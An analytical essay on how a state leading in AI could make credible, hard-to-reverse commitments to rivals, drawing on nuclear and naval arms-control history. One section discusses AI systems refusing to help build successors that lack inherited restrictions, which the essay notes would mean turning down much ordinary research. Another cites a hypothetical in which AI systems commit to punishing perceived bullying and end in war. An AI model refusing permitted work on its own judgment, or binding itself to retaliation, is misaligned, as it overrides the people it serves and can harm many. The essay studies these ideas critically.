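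The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better sequence. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that President Truman would not give up the American ones. If Gromyko was right, the plan's failure is weak evidence about how a rival would respond if it believed a monopolist's offer.

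The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 got further. The United States could afford to outbuild every other navy and had begun to do so, but its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, many of them still under construction. Britain and Japan scrapped ships as well, and the five powers that signed agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Japan agreed to limit its battleships to 60% of the American or British total. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan accepted similar limits on some of its own islands.

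At the end of 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty. A battleship took three or four years to build, so its rivals had time to respond. Japan began the *Yamato*, one of the two largest battleships ever built, in November 1937, eight days after the United States began a new battleship of its own. The long rebuild time thus kept either side from gaining much in battleships when the treaty collapsed.

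The bases fared worse. They were still weak when the treaty lapsed, and in 1939 Congress refused to pay for improvements to Guam's harbour. Japan captured Guam in December 1941 and had taken the Philippines by the following May. The United States had continued its restraint after the agreement that justified it ended, though Congress deserves some of the blame because it had several years to act.

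The treaty also concentrated on battleships, which admirals then thought decisive. The American and Japanese navies built aircraft carriers from some of the hulls they would otherwise have scrapped, as the treaty permitted, and carriers mattered more than battleships in the war that followed.

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted its main laboratories and factories to other work. The sacrifice was small because the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its officials thought biological weapons unreliable. They also did not want to advertise a cheap means of mass killing to poorer states.

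The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans such weapons but provides for no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's claim to have given up biological weapons and assumed the Americans were hiding their work too. The United States had in fact given up its weapons, but it had no means of proving it.

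### Two equals destroy their missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union did better when they disarmed together. Under a treaty they signed in December 1987, they destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side kept a permanent team of inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

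The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted for three decades. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. It was also concerned about China, which had never signed the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned.

Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. It could do so quickly because the missile was a version of one its navy had used for decades, and the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships. Deployment took longer, and the army first sent a launcher of this type abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines. Destroying the old missiles had removed less capability than one would expect from the number destroyed, because both countries had kept close substitutes.

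### Why weak states don't trust strong ones

A state that disarms under pressure needs to believe that the pressure will stop. Reid Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that strong states often fail to get their way because their targets take the threats seriously but doubt that complying will end the pressure. American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how one counts.

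Pauly calls the problem the assurance dilemma. When a state makes its threats more believable, it tends to make its promise to withhold punishment less believable. A stronger state can hurt its target more easily, whether the target has refused or complied.

A little algebra makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose the target values its weapons at V and would lose P if punished. Let t be the chance of punishment if it refuses and a the chance of punishment even if it complies. It should comply only if

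V < (t − a) × P

If V is 3, P is 10, t is 60% and a is 20%, the right side is 4 and the target complies. If the stronger state then builds up its forces until t is 90% and a is 70%, the right side falls to 2 and the target refuses, although the threat is more believable. Doubling the punishment to 20 would bring the right side back to 4. This fits Pauly's view that targets accept weaker assurances when the threatened punishment is worse. It may also explain the episode that fits the theory least well. In 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its secret weapons work although nobody had tried to reassure it.

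Pauly finds three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The stronger state may have other complaints and use the same sanctions to pursue them. Another country, or another part of the stronger state's government, may punish the target on its own. Or the target may, by complying, reveal something that makes its enemies angrier. The remedies are to attach a separate punishment to each demand, to keep potential spoilers out of the talks, and to show the target how much its enemies already know.

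Iraq had all these fears in the 1990s. It destroyed its weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991 but disclosed only what it thought its enemies already knew. By the end of the decade, Saddam Hussein had concluded that sanctions would continue whether or not he admitted inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. As with the American biological programme, the removal was real but convinced no one because outsiders couldn't confirm it.

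Pauly distinguishes this kind of assurance, which accompanies a threat, from a general promise not to harm another state. A leading AI state might offer only the general promise. But if it also demanded that its rivals halt their programmes, the rivals would have the same reasons for doubt as Iraq did, and they would also be dealing with a state that was growing stronger.

### Libya and Ukraine

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up a nuclear programme that was far from producing a bomb. He had bought centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and a warhead design from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, but by 2002 Libya had only one working set of nine centrifuges. Pauly recounts how the United States and Britain persuaded him to give it up in secret talks during 2003, which they hid even from Israel and from hardliners in Washington. When they seized a shipment of centrifuge parts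 bound for Libya, they told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. Qaddafi's son later said this discretion had convinced his father that the two countries were not looking for an excuse to attack.

Qaddafi still hesitated after American soldiers captured Saddam in December, and agreed only after a half-hour phone call from the British prime minister, Tony Blair. By September 2004 everything he had bought from Khan had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. In 2006 Britain promised in writing not to use force against Libya.

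In 2011 both countries joined an air campaign that helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, who was killed that October. Before the campaign, as his forces were about to attack a rebel city, President Obama's advisers argued about how to prevent a massacre. Pauly searched the memoirs of those involved and found that the 2003 bargain hardly came up in their discussions. A few junior staff members worried that Iran and others might conclude they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

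So nobody seems to have weighed the promise and decided that breaking it was worthwhile. The new governments in Washington and London were occupied with other matters. This is a more ordinary version of the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, in which a leader's intentions change after it makes a promise. A rival would have to worry about a future government that wanted to dominate it, and also about one that had forgotten why earlier governments promised not to dominate it.

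Ukraine gave up much more. It inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In December 1994, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Ukraine also received fuel for its nuclear power stations and help with the cost of dismantling missiles. The last warheads went to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

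It is hard to know whether Ukraine would have been safer with the warheads. They were on its territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine could make missiles but had no plant for enriching uranium or producing warheads, so it would have struggled to maintain an arsenal. But once Ukraine had sent the warheads away, it could not quickly get them back, while Russia could go back on its promises at any time.

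### Iran's deal and what followed

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China lifted sanctions in exchange for physical changes to its nuclear program, which Iran had to make first. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) certified the changes before the sanctions ended in January 2016. Iran had eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium, removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and taken out more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total.

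These steps were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb. A summary from Senator Manchin's office put this at two to three months before the deal and at least a year after it. Iran sent more than 25,000 pounds of uranium to Russia in one shipment. That shipment alone more than tripled the breakout time, according to the US secretary of state, John Kerry, quoted in USIP's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal*.

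Some of the steps were more permanent than others. Iran filled the reactor core with concrete, so it could never use that core again. But it could take the centrifuges back out of monitored storage, and it could replace the uranium by enriching more.

Reversing the sanctions relief was easier still. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began to restore American sanctions, 28 months after they had ended. He cited no evidence that Iran had broken the agreement, and Iran kept to it for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. European governments opposed the decision, but most European companies left Iran because the United States threatened to punish them.

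Pauly treats what happened next as a natural experiment. Iran had agreed to negotiate when sanctions had cut its oil exports to just over a million barrels a day. By 2020 exports had fallen below half a million, yet Iran was enriching more uranium, and it eventually reached 60% enrichment, close to the level used in weapons. Pauly argues that Iran no longer believed compliance would bring relief. The United States had listed twelve demands, many unrelated to nuclear weapons, and some officials had hinted that they wanted to overthrow Iran's government. The comparison is suggestive, but the pandemic also reduced oil sales in 2020, and Iran may have learned to live with sanctions.

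When President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". The talks failed, and by 2022 American officials thought Iran could produce enough material for a bomb within weeks.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran stopped inspectors from visiting them. That September, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to bring back UN sanctions. No member of the Security Council could veto this step, and only four of the fifteen voted to continue sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

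The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that promised a permanent end to the war, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. The published text committed the United States to "terminate all types of sanctions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). But officials who read a draft to journalists had described sanctions that the United States would waive rather than permanently end, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. In November President Trump announced that the United States did not need a deal with Iran.

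When Iran gave up capability by agreement, inspectors knew in 2016 how much uranium it had left. Since the attacks, the IAEA hasn't been able to establish how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran has or where it is, and the agency's latest estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day Israel first attacked, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In November 2026 the agency reported regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran probably stores some of this uranium (Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). Bombing destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but it also ended the monitoring that would have shown whether Iran was rebuilding. A state that sabotaged a rival's data centres might likewise lose track of the chips that survived.

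### Did removal outlast the promises?

The rebuild times in this table are rough, and the one for the United States in 1946 is little more than a guess.

| Case | Stronger side | What it involved giving up | Time to rebuild | Promised in return | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | American bombs, but only in the last stage | Perhaps a year or two | International control of all dangerous nuclear work | No deal, then an arms race |
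| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, potentially | Large warships and stronger Pacific bases | Three or four years for a battleship | Similar limits on other navies | Japan left in 1936 |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | United States, by a shrinking margin | All biological weapons | Months to a few years | Nothing | Secret Soviet programme |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Neither | 2,692 missiles | Days to a test, years to deployment | The same from the other side | US withdrawal in 2019 |
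| Ukraine, 1994 | Russia | About 1,900 long-range warheads | Many years | Respect for its borders | Russian attacks in 2014 and 2022 |
| Libya, 2003 | United States and Britain | An early nuclear programme | Years | Normal relations, later a British pledge not to use force | Air campaign in 2011 |
| Iran, 2015 | United States and its partners | Most of its uranium, a reactor core and centrifuges | About a year for one bomb's material | Relief from sanctions | US exit in 2018, then war |

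In Ukraine and Libya, the removal clearly lasted longer than the promise made in return. In Iran, it only partly did. Iran had replaced its uranium within a few years of the American exit, but it had not got the Arak reactor running when Israel bombed it in 2025. The two agreements in which both sides disarmed are different because each state exchanged its own removal for the other's, and both were free to rebuild when the agreements ended.

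This pattern is partly to be expected, since building a weapon takes longer than breaking a promise. The lasting removal of Ukraine's warheads also helped the wrong party, Russia, while Ukraine was left with a promise that Russia could withdraw at any time.

These cases are also among the most famous failures, and promises have sometimes held. Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their Soviet warheads in return for the same assurances Ukraine received, and Russia has invaded neither, though Belarus is a close Russian ally. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba after President Kennedy pledged not to invade the island. Pauly thinks this pledge mattered more than Kennedy's secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States kept the no-invasion pledge for the rest of the Cold War, but breaking it would have risked war with a nuclear power,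 a risk that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not face.

Removing a capability can also constrain a country's future governments. South Africa's white government secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before apartheid ended. According to Pauly, its leaders did not want a Black-majority government to inherit the bombs. Their motive was racist, but dismantling the bombs limited a successor whose choices they could not control, which no promise of theirs could have done. A country leading in AI could use removal in the same way if it worried about its own future governments.

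No state in the table gave up the means of dominating everyone else. The United States offered to in 1946, but said it would do so only after its rivals had lost the ability to catch up. In 1922 it settled for naval equality with Britain, and in 1969 it gave up biological weapons, which it did not much want. Ukraine, Libya and Iran gave up capability in agreements with far stronger states and received mostly promises in return. Proposals for a leading AI state to place its compute abroad or lock it would instead require the stronger side to give up capability, and no historical case really tests them.

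AI would also be harder to give up than most of these weapons. Battleships had no civilian use, and scrapping them saved money, whereas a state that gives up AI chips also loses research and income. A government could also hand over an AI model and keep a copy, which Ukraine could not do with the warheads it sent to Russia. Biological weapons are probably the closest precedent, since researchers can develop them in ordinary-looking laboratories and the same skills are useful in medicine. One side cheated on the ban on those weapons for two decades. Large data centres are much easier to find than laboratories, though, so an agreement about compute could be more like the 1987 missile treaty, as long as small or hidden sites could not do the same work.

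## Which commitments can be made irreversible?

Some commitments are much easier to undo than others. The United States tested a banned type of missile within weeks of leaving the 1987 missile treaty, while Ukraine would have needed many years to replace the warheads it sent to Russia.

Irreversibility is the degree to which undoing a commitment would be slow, costly and visible. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London research group VERTIC, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) argue for treating it as a scale, because a country with enough money and determination can always build nuclear weapons again. In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) agree that no technical step is fully irreversible, and add that disarmament must therefore be maintained long after the last weapon is gone.

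Governments also use the term "irreversibility" when discussing nuclear disarmament. Norway and the United Kingdom's *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2021), a working paper for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, lists irreversibility, verifiability and transparency as essential principles of disarmament. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, 39 countries backed Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*. They included only one of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, the United Kingdom, so the principle seems most popular with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

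### Degrees of nuclear disarmament

A nuclear arsenal depends on enriched uranium or plutonium, the facilities that produce them and turn them into warheads, knowledge, and the institutions that employ the experts. Nick Ritchie, who led research on irreversible disarmament at the University of York, treats it as the "unmaking" of this whole complex.

Cliff and colleagues describe five degrees of irreversibility, each adding something to the one before. The last column of the table suggests a rough AI equivalent for each.

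| Degree | What a nuclear state adds | Rough equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes its warheads apart and stops making material for new ones | Stops using its most dangerous models and training new ones |
| 2 | Destroys the pits, the metal cores of the warheads | Deletes the models' weights |
| 3 | Destroys all its weapons-usable material and lets inspectors monitor its nuclear sites | Destroys most of its AI chips and lets inspectors monitor the rest |
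| 4 | Closes all plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, including civilian ones | Closes its chip factories and the companies that supply them |
| 5 | Closes every nuclear facility, including power stations | Closes every large data centre |

Mayhew and colleagues estimated how much time some of these steps would add before a country could build ten or more weapons. A country that destroyed its pits but kept the factory that made them could produce new ones in months to a year. Disposing of the material would add at least two to five years. Closing the military plants that produce it would add about five years, and closing the civilian ones as well would add five to ten, or perhaps more.

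Closing production plants and destroying stockpiles are each less effective without the other. Cliff and colleagues point out that closing plants makes little difference if the country still has a large stockpile. Similarly, a leading AI state that closed its chip factories would still have the chips they had already made for it, and one that destroyed its chips could order more if the factories stayed open.

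How thorough a step needs to be also depends on what alternatives are available. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended making surplus weapons plutonium about as hard to use as the plutonium in spent fuel from ordinary power stations. The world has much more plutonium in spent fuel, so going further would have added little security. Likewise, a state that deletes an AI model reassures nobody if an equally capable one is free to download.

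How irreversible a commitment is depends on the fastest way a state could regain the capability it gave up. Suppose a state has dismantled its chip industry and deleted a model. Rebuilding the industry would take ten years, and retraining the model would take two weeks once the state had the chips. The state would need about ten years to recover the model if it had no other source of chips, but only about one year if it could buy enough abroad within a year.

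### Chips and factories

Inspectors can watch a state crush its chips, and crushed chips cannot be repaired. But if its suppliers keep delivering, the state can replace most of its stock within months and build a large data centre in about two years. If states had also dismantled the supply chain, the state would first have to rebuild the chip factories and their suppliers, which would probably take many years.

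Rebuilding a factory is also more visible than restocking a data centre. Mayhew and colleagues expect other countries to notice new enrichment plants because the plants take so long to build. They also think confirming that a known site is empty can be easier than checking that it is keeping to limits, although proving that a whole country has no hidden site is very hard. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a chip factory has been demolished more easily than they could confirm that a working one makes only chips for phones.

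Access for outsiders also matters. France dismantled its plants for making weapons material and let diplomats, independent experts and foreign journalists visit them. North Korea said in 2018 that it had destroyed its nuclear test site, but it let in only journalists. Other countries now suspect it of rebuilding the site.

Some ways of disabling equipment are much easier to reverse than destroying it. North Korea once disabled parts of its main nuclear complex under an agreement designed to delay a restart by only about a year. Plutonium buried in deep boreholes would be out of reach for thieves, but the state that controlled the site could dig it up. A government that switched off its chips and put them in a warehouse could likewise turn them back on.

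### Model weights

Deleting a model's weights achieves little if the state keeps its chips, training data and code. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them could repeat that training in about 12 days. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored sites, would take about 20 years. Better algorithms would shorten both times. The strongest models of 2026 took far more computing to train, but their developers also have far more chips.

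The state may not need to retrain the model, because it may have kept a copy. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 fits on a portable hard drive. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with documents. Cliff and colleagues quote the analysts James Acton and George Perkovich, who think nobody could conclusively verify that a state had kept no sensitive papers, just as nobody can now establish how far the weapon designs sold by A. Q. Khan's network have spread. When South Africa disarmed, it also destroyed its weapons programme's software, which Mayhew and colleagues say would be much harder to do today.

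Nuclear engineers can disable a warhead without taking it apart by pushing steel wire through a small tube into the hollow pit until the pit is full. The explosives then can't compress it enough to set off a chain reaction. To undo this, the owner would have to dismantle the warhead, cut open the pit and remake it. Inspectors can confirm that the wire is there from a gamma-ray image of a small patch, without learning much about the design. Nothing like this would work for an AI model, because damaging one copy leaves the others intact.

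A state might make its deletion of a model more believable by planning for it before training began. If both sides watched the data centre from the first day and checked everything that left it, the rival would have some reason to believe that no copy existed. This would not help with models that states have already trained in private.

### Knowledge and institutions

Nobody can withdraw a training method once it has been published, but the unwritten part of a skill is easier to lose. Machinists who make parts for nuclear weapons learn much of their craft on the job, and Acton and Perkovich think that if a generation of them died without training successors, later machinists would have to reinvent some of it. But losing this knowledge only delays rebuilding the capability. Mayhew and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project took about four years to build the first bombs, starting with almost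 no specialised knowledge or facilities.

No source gives a similar estimate for AI. AI skills might last longer than nuclear ones, because AI systems now do some AI research. A state that had dismissed all its AI researchers but kept one capable model would still have much of their knowledge.

When an institution closes, its former staff keep their knowledge. After South Africa ended its nuclear programme, 16 former weapons experts threatened to sell secrets, though they later said they were bluffing to get better pensions. Mayhew and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably monitor a ban on weapons research spending while universities and companies do similar work for civilian purposes. Monitoring such a ban would be at least as hard for AI, since private companies do most of the leading research and could quickly hire people back.

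Other institutions help keep a commitment in place. Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended ten years after the two sides had destroyed their missiles, although the treaty continued. Mayhew and colleagues think the lack of inspections allowed the suspicions that later ended the treaty. An agreement on AI chips would have the same weakness if inspections stopped once the states had destroyed the agreed number of chips.

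### AI systems that bind their successors

The most far-reaching proposal, by Patell and Guest, is for each AI system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same restrictions. If this worked every time, the commitment would pass from each generation to the next.

A commitment to build a restriction into all AI systems could become harder to undo as AI improved. Suppose these systems make research ten times as fast. After two years, people who wanted an equally capable system without the restriction would need 20 years to repeat the research without AI help. With other commitments, progress in AI usually makes it easier for a state to regain what it gave up.

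The 20 years would shrink if the government had kept an older system without the restriction, could obtain one from elsewhere, or could remove the restriction from the systems it had. At present it could remove the restriction easily, since it would hold the weights. The chain therefore requires refusal that survives deliberate retraining by the model's owner, which current methods don't provide. Patell and Guest expect that making a restriction last through many generations would be even harder than making one system refuse reliably.

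A system would also have to know what it was helping to build. Much AI research is general, and a faster training method would be as useful for a successor without the restriction as for one with it. So the system would have to either turn down a lot of ordinary research or trust its government's account of how it would use the results. Before helping with a finished design, it would need to check that the restriction was there, which human researchers can't yet do with confidence.

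Even if all this worked, rivals would still have to rule out secret systems without the restriction.

### Can a penalty be irreversible?

A commitment that changes incentives leaves the leader able to break its promise, so the leader has no lost capability to rebuild. The commitment's reversibility depends on how long the leader would need to escape the penalty and whether others would notice.

Treaties usually make withdrawal easy. Rodgers and Williams, in *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), observe that negotiators want agreements to last but need them to be flexible enough for governments to accept. A withdrawal clause makes an agreement easier to undo, but fewer states might join without one. A notice period gives other countries some warning, if the withdrawing country's leader respects it.

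Some parts of a treaty could still apply after a state withdraws. Cliff and colleagues cite a proposal by an international commission that inspections should continue after a state leaves a treaty banning the production of weapons material. The state could still expel the inspectors, but it would be openly breaking the law instead of using a right to leave.

A government can ruin in a day a reputation that took decades to earn, so reputation doesn't delay it from breaking a commitment. It can also repeal its own laws. Patell and Guest suggest requiring a public process before anyone in government changes the rules that make AI models respect other countries' sovereignty, and audits if someone removes those rules. This would make changes more visible, but a determined government could still make them quickly.

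Penalties that other countries control are harder for a state to cancel. When Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, they used a procedure that no country could veto. States could write a similar rule into an agreement on AI. However, Iran was much weaker than the countries that punished it, while a leading AI state might become strong enough to ignore sanctions it could not legally block.

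The leader might also replace whatever it stood to lose. If the penalty is the loss of chips held abroad, the leader can escape it by building enough chips at home. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. But a government that expected to rule the world might be willing to lose them.

Even an automatic penalty, such as a mechanism that disables the leader's own weapons if the leader strikes first, is hard to cancel only if the leader has given up the ability to cancel it. Giving up that ability is itself a capability-removing commitment. If the mechanism is on the leader's territory, the leader's engineers may be able to disconnect it in secret. They can't do so if another state controls the mechanism or has sealed it in a way they can't defeat.

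Mayhew and colleagues think the strongest sanction against a state that rebuilds nuclear weapons is the prospect that others will do the same. Each country would be acting in its own interest, so nobody would have to organise this penalty, and the offender couldn't call it off. For AI, this sanction would work only if rivals could restart their programmes before the leading state gained a decisive advantage.

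### Ranking the options

The order below is a judgement, and several of the times are rough guesses. For penalties, the time is how long the leader would need to escape them.

| Commitment, from most to least irreversible | Likely time to undo | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle AI chips and their supply chain | Probably many years | Hidden chips, suppliers outside the agreement, or AI that speeds up rebuilding |
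| Dismantle large data centres but keep chip factories | About two years | Converting other buildings that have enough power |
| Destroy chips but keep factories and data centres | Months | Taking chips from civilian users |
| Place chips under another country's control | Months | Seizing them by force |
| Delete model weights but keep chips | Days or weeks | A hidden copy, which cuts the time to almost nothing |
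| Install an automatic penalty at home | Unknown, perhaps days | Engineers who already know how to disconnect it |
| Sign a treaty with a withdrawal clause | The notice period, often months | Ignoring the notice period |
| Rely on reputation or domestic law | Almost none | Nothing needs to |

The table omits restrictions that AI systems pass on to their successors because nobody knows whether they would work. With today's methods, they would belong near the bottom, since the owner could remove them by retraining. If researchers found a way to prevent that, these restrictions might belong at the top.

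The commitments also differ in whether the leader can make them alone. It can delete a model immediately, but it can't dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips without the consent of other countries, because no single country has all of it. Taiwan makes most of the chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so both would have to give up major industries to make the leader's promise believable.

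## When is irreversible restraint dangerous?

A rival can rely on a commitment that would take the leader ten years to undo, but the leader would need the same ten years to undo it if it turned out to be a mistake. For example, a state that has dismantled its chip industry can't rebuild it any faster even if it has a good reason to.

Much of the writing on this danger concerns a related kind of restraint, in which developers slow AI down to gain time to make it safe. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, supports such restraint in a 2026 essay and describes several ways it could do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists others in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Most of their warnings also apply to a state that limits its AI to reassure a rival, because it would use many of the same methods.

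### How a leader could come to regret its commitment

Irreversible restraint can be dangerous when a rival may cheat. If both states agree to destroy most of their chips and one hides some, the honest state may need years to recover. Better algorithms would let the cheating state do more with the chips it hid. Carlsmith calculates that, at recent rates of algorithmic progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader had stopped, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

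A third state may catch up, since an agreement between two countries doesn't bind anyone else. Suppose a third state will reach the leader's present position in four years, and the leader would need five years to rebuild its chip industry. To stay level, the leader would have to start rebuilding before it had finished dismantling. Carlsmith worries especially about democracies losing ground to authoritarian states, which might use AI to make their power permanent.

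The leader may have misjudged the threat. It could give up a great deal to prevent an attack nobody was planning, or renounce an advantage that was never technically possible. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

Restraint can also hinder defence and safety work. Chips that could help design a weapon could also help a country find flaws in its own software. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the research on keeping later systems under control, and they would need a lot of compute for it. A state that destroyed its chips would stop that research as well as dangerous research.

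He also thinks it would be hard to decide when development may resume. A developer might have to show inspectors its most valuable secrets to prove that its next system was safe. If some inspectors came from a rival state, the secrets could soon reach that state's hidden projects. The two states might therefore settle for a ban with no procedure for approving new systems. This is the simplest agreement to write, but it would probably be the hardest to end.

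Finally, the rules may be bad. Enforcing limits on AI everywhere could require a very powerful authority, and Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it might concentrate power, particularly if one country enforced the limits through military dominance. Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Whenever the pause is due to end, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors may do the same. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but not if a single state or international body controlled the decision.

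### A simple test

An irreversible commitment is worth making if

reduction in the chance of attack × cost of an attack > chance of error × loss from being stuck

Suppose an attack would do the leader 100 units of harm, and the commitment lowers the chance of an attack by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is 10 units. If being stuck with a mistaken commitment would do 40 units of harm, the expected loss is 8 units when the chance of error is 20% and 12 units when it is 30%. The leader should commit in the first case but not in the second. The expected benefit and loss are equal when the chance of error is 25%.

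The longer a commitment lasts, the more likely it is to become a mistake. If the chance is 3% each year, it is about 14% over five years and 26% over ten. With the other numbers unchanged, a five-year commitment passes the test and a ten-year one narrowly fails. The loss from being stuck may also be much larger than 40. If a third state could dominate the leader as a result, the loss might be as bad as an attack, and the leader should then accept no more than a 10% chance of such a mistake.

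The test compares committing now with never committing, but the leader could also wait. Take the 20% case, in which committing now is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Suppose the leader will learn within a year whether the commitment would be a mistake, and a year's delay loses a fifth of the protection. A leader who waits will commit only if it is safe, which has an 80% chance, and will then gain 8. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the leader should wait even though the commitment passes the test.

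Waiting would still be worth 3.2 if the evidence were right only 75% of the time. But waiting makes little sense if most of the danger of attack falls within the coming year. Even with perfect evidence, the leader should commit at once if the delay would lose more than three-quarters of the protection.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about when to launch a superintelligence. In one of his models, developers repeatedly test a system whose risk they don't know. They do best by launching early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, which beats any launch date fixed in advance. He warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

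### The pressure to commit too early

Some commitments benefit whoever makes them first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both drivers throw their wheels away at the same moment, they crash.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argues that this could happen to advanced AI systems. All of them would benefit from learning more before committing, but each has a reason to commit before the others do. In his example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, and when they meet years later they fight an all-out war. Kokotajlo says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

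States could make the same mistake with threats. Suppose one state sets up a system that automatically sabotages any foreign project in which AI designs its own successors, while another sets up automatic retaliation against sabotage. Each means only to deter the other. If neither finds out about the other's system in time, a research project could start a war that neither state wanted.

Promises of restraint are less prone to this, because two states' promises not to attack each other can't conflict. Each state would usually prefer the other to disarm first, so delay is the more common problem. A leading state is likely to act hastily when it fears an imminent attack and offers a drastic commitment to prevent it. It would then have little time to check the terms for mistakes.

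### The case for a way out

Research on treaties suggests that an agreement can last longer if states can temporarily suspend their obligations without leaving it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied escape clauses, which allow this. In their model, two identical countries repeatedly set trade barriers, and occasionally a government comes under unexpected pressure to protect a domestic industry. Without an escape clause, enough pressure makes it break the agreement, and cooperation ends. With one, it pays a penalty, protects the industry for one period and then resumes cooperation.

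If the penalty for using the clause is too small, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too large, they never use it, and pressure on one of them eventually destroys the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner find some support for this in the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A country that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation, and countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which carried a smaller penalty, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

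A way out can also make an agreement easier to reach. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) treats cooperation as two successive problems, choosing a deal and then enforcing it. Rosendorff and Milner quote its finding that states bargain harder, and for longer, when they expect to live with the result for a long time. A leader in AI would presumably contest even small cuts to its compute if they were permanent.

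Time limits can have the same effect. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that permanence does not make a treaty a more serious commitment. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the world market among exporters. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the deal would expire, and by 1983 later agreements had reduced Brazil's share of exports from 39.2% to 30.8%. Permanent treaties sometimes last because they require little of their members.

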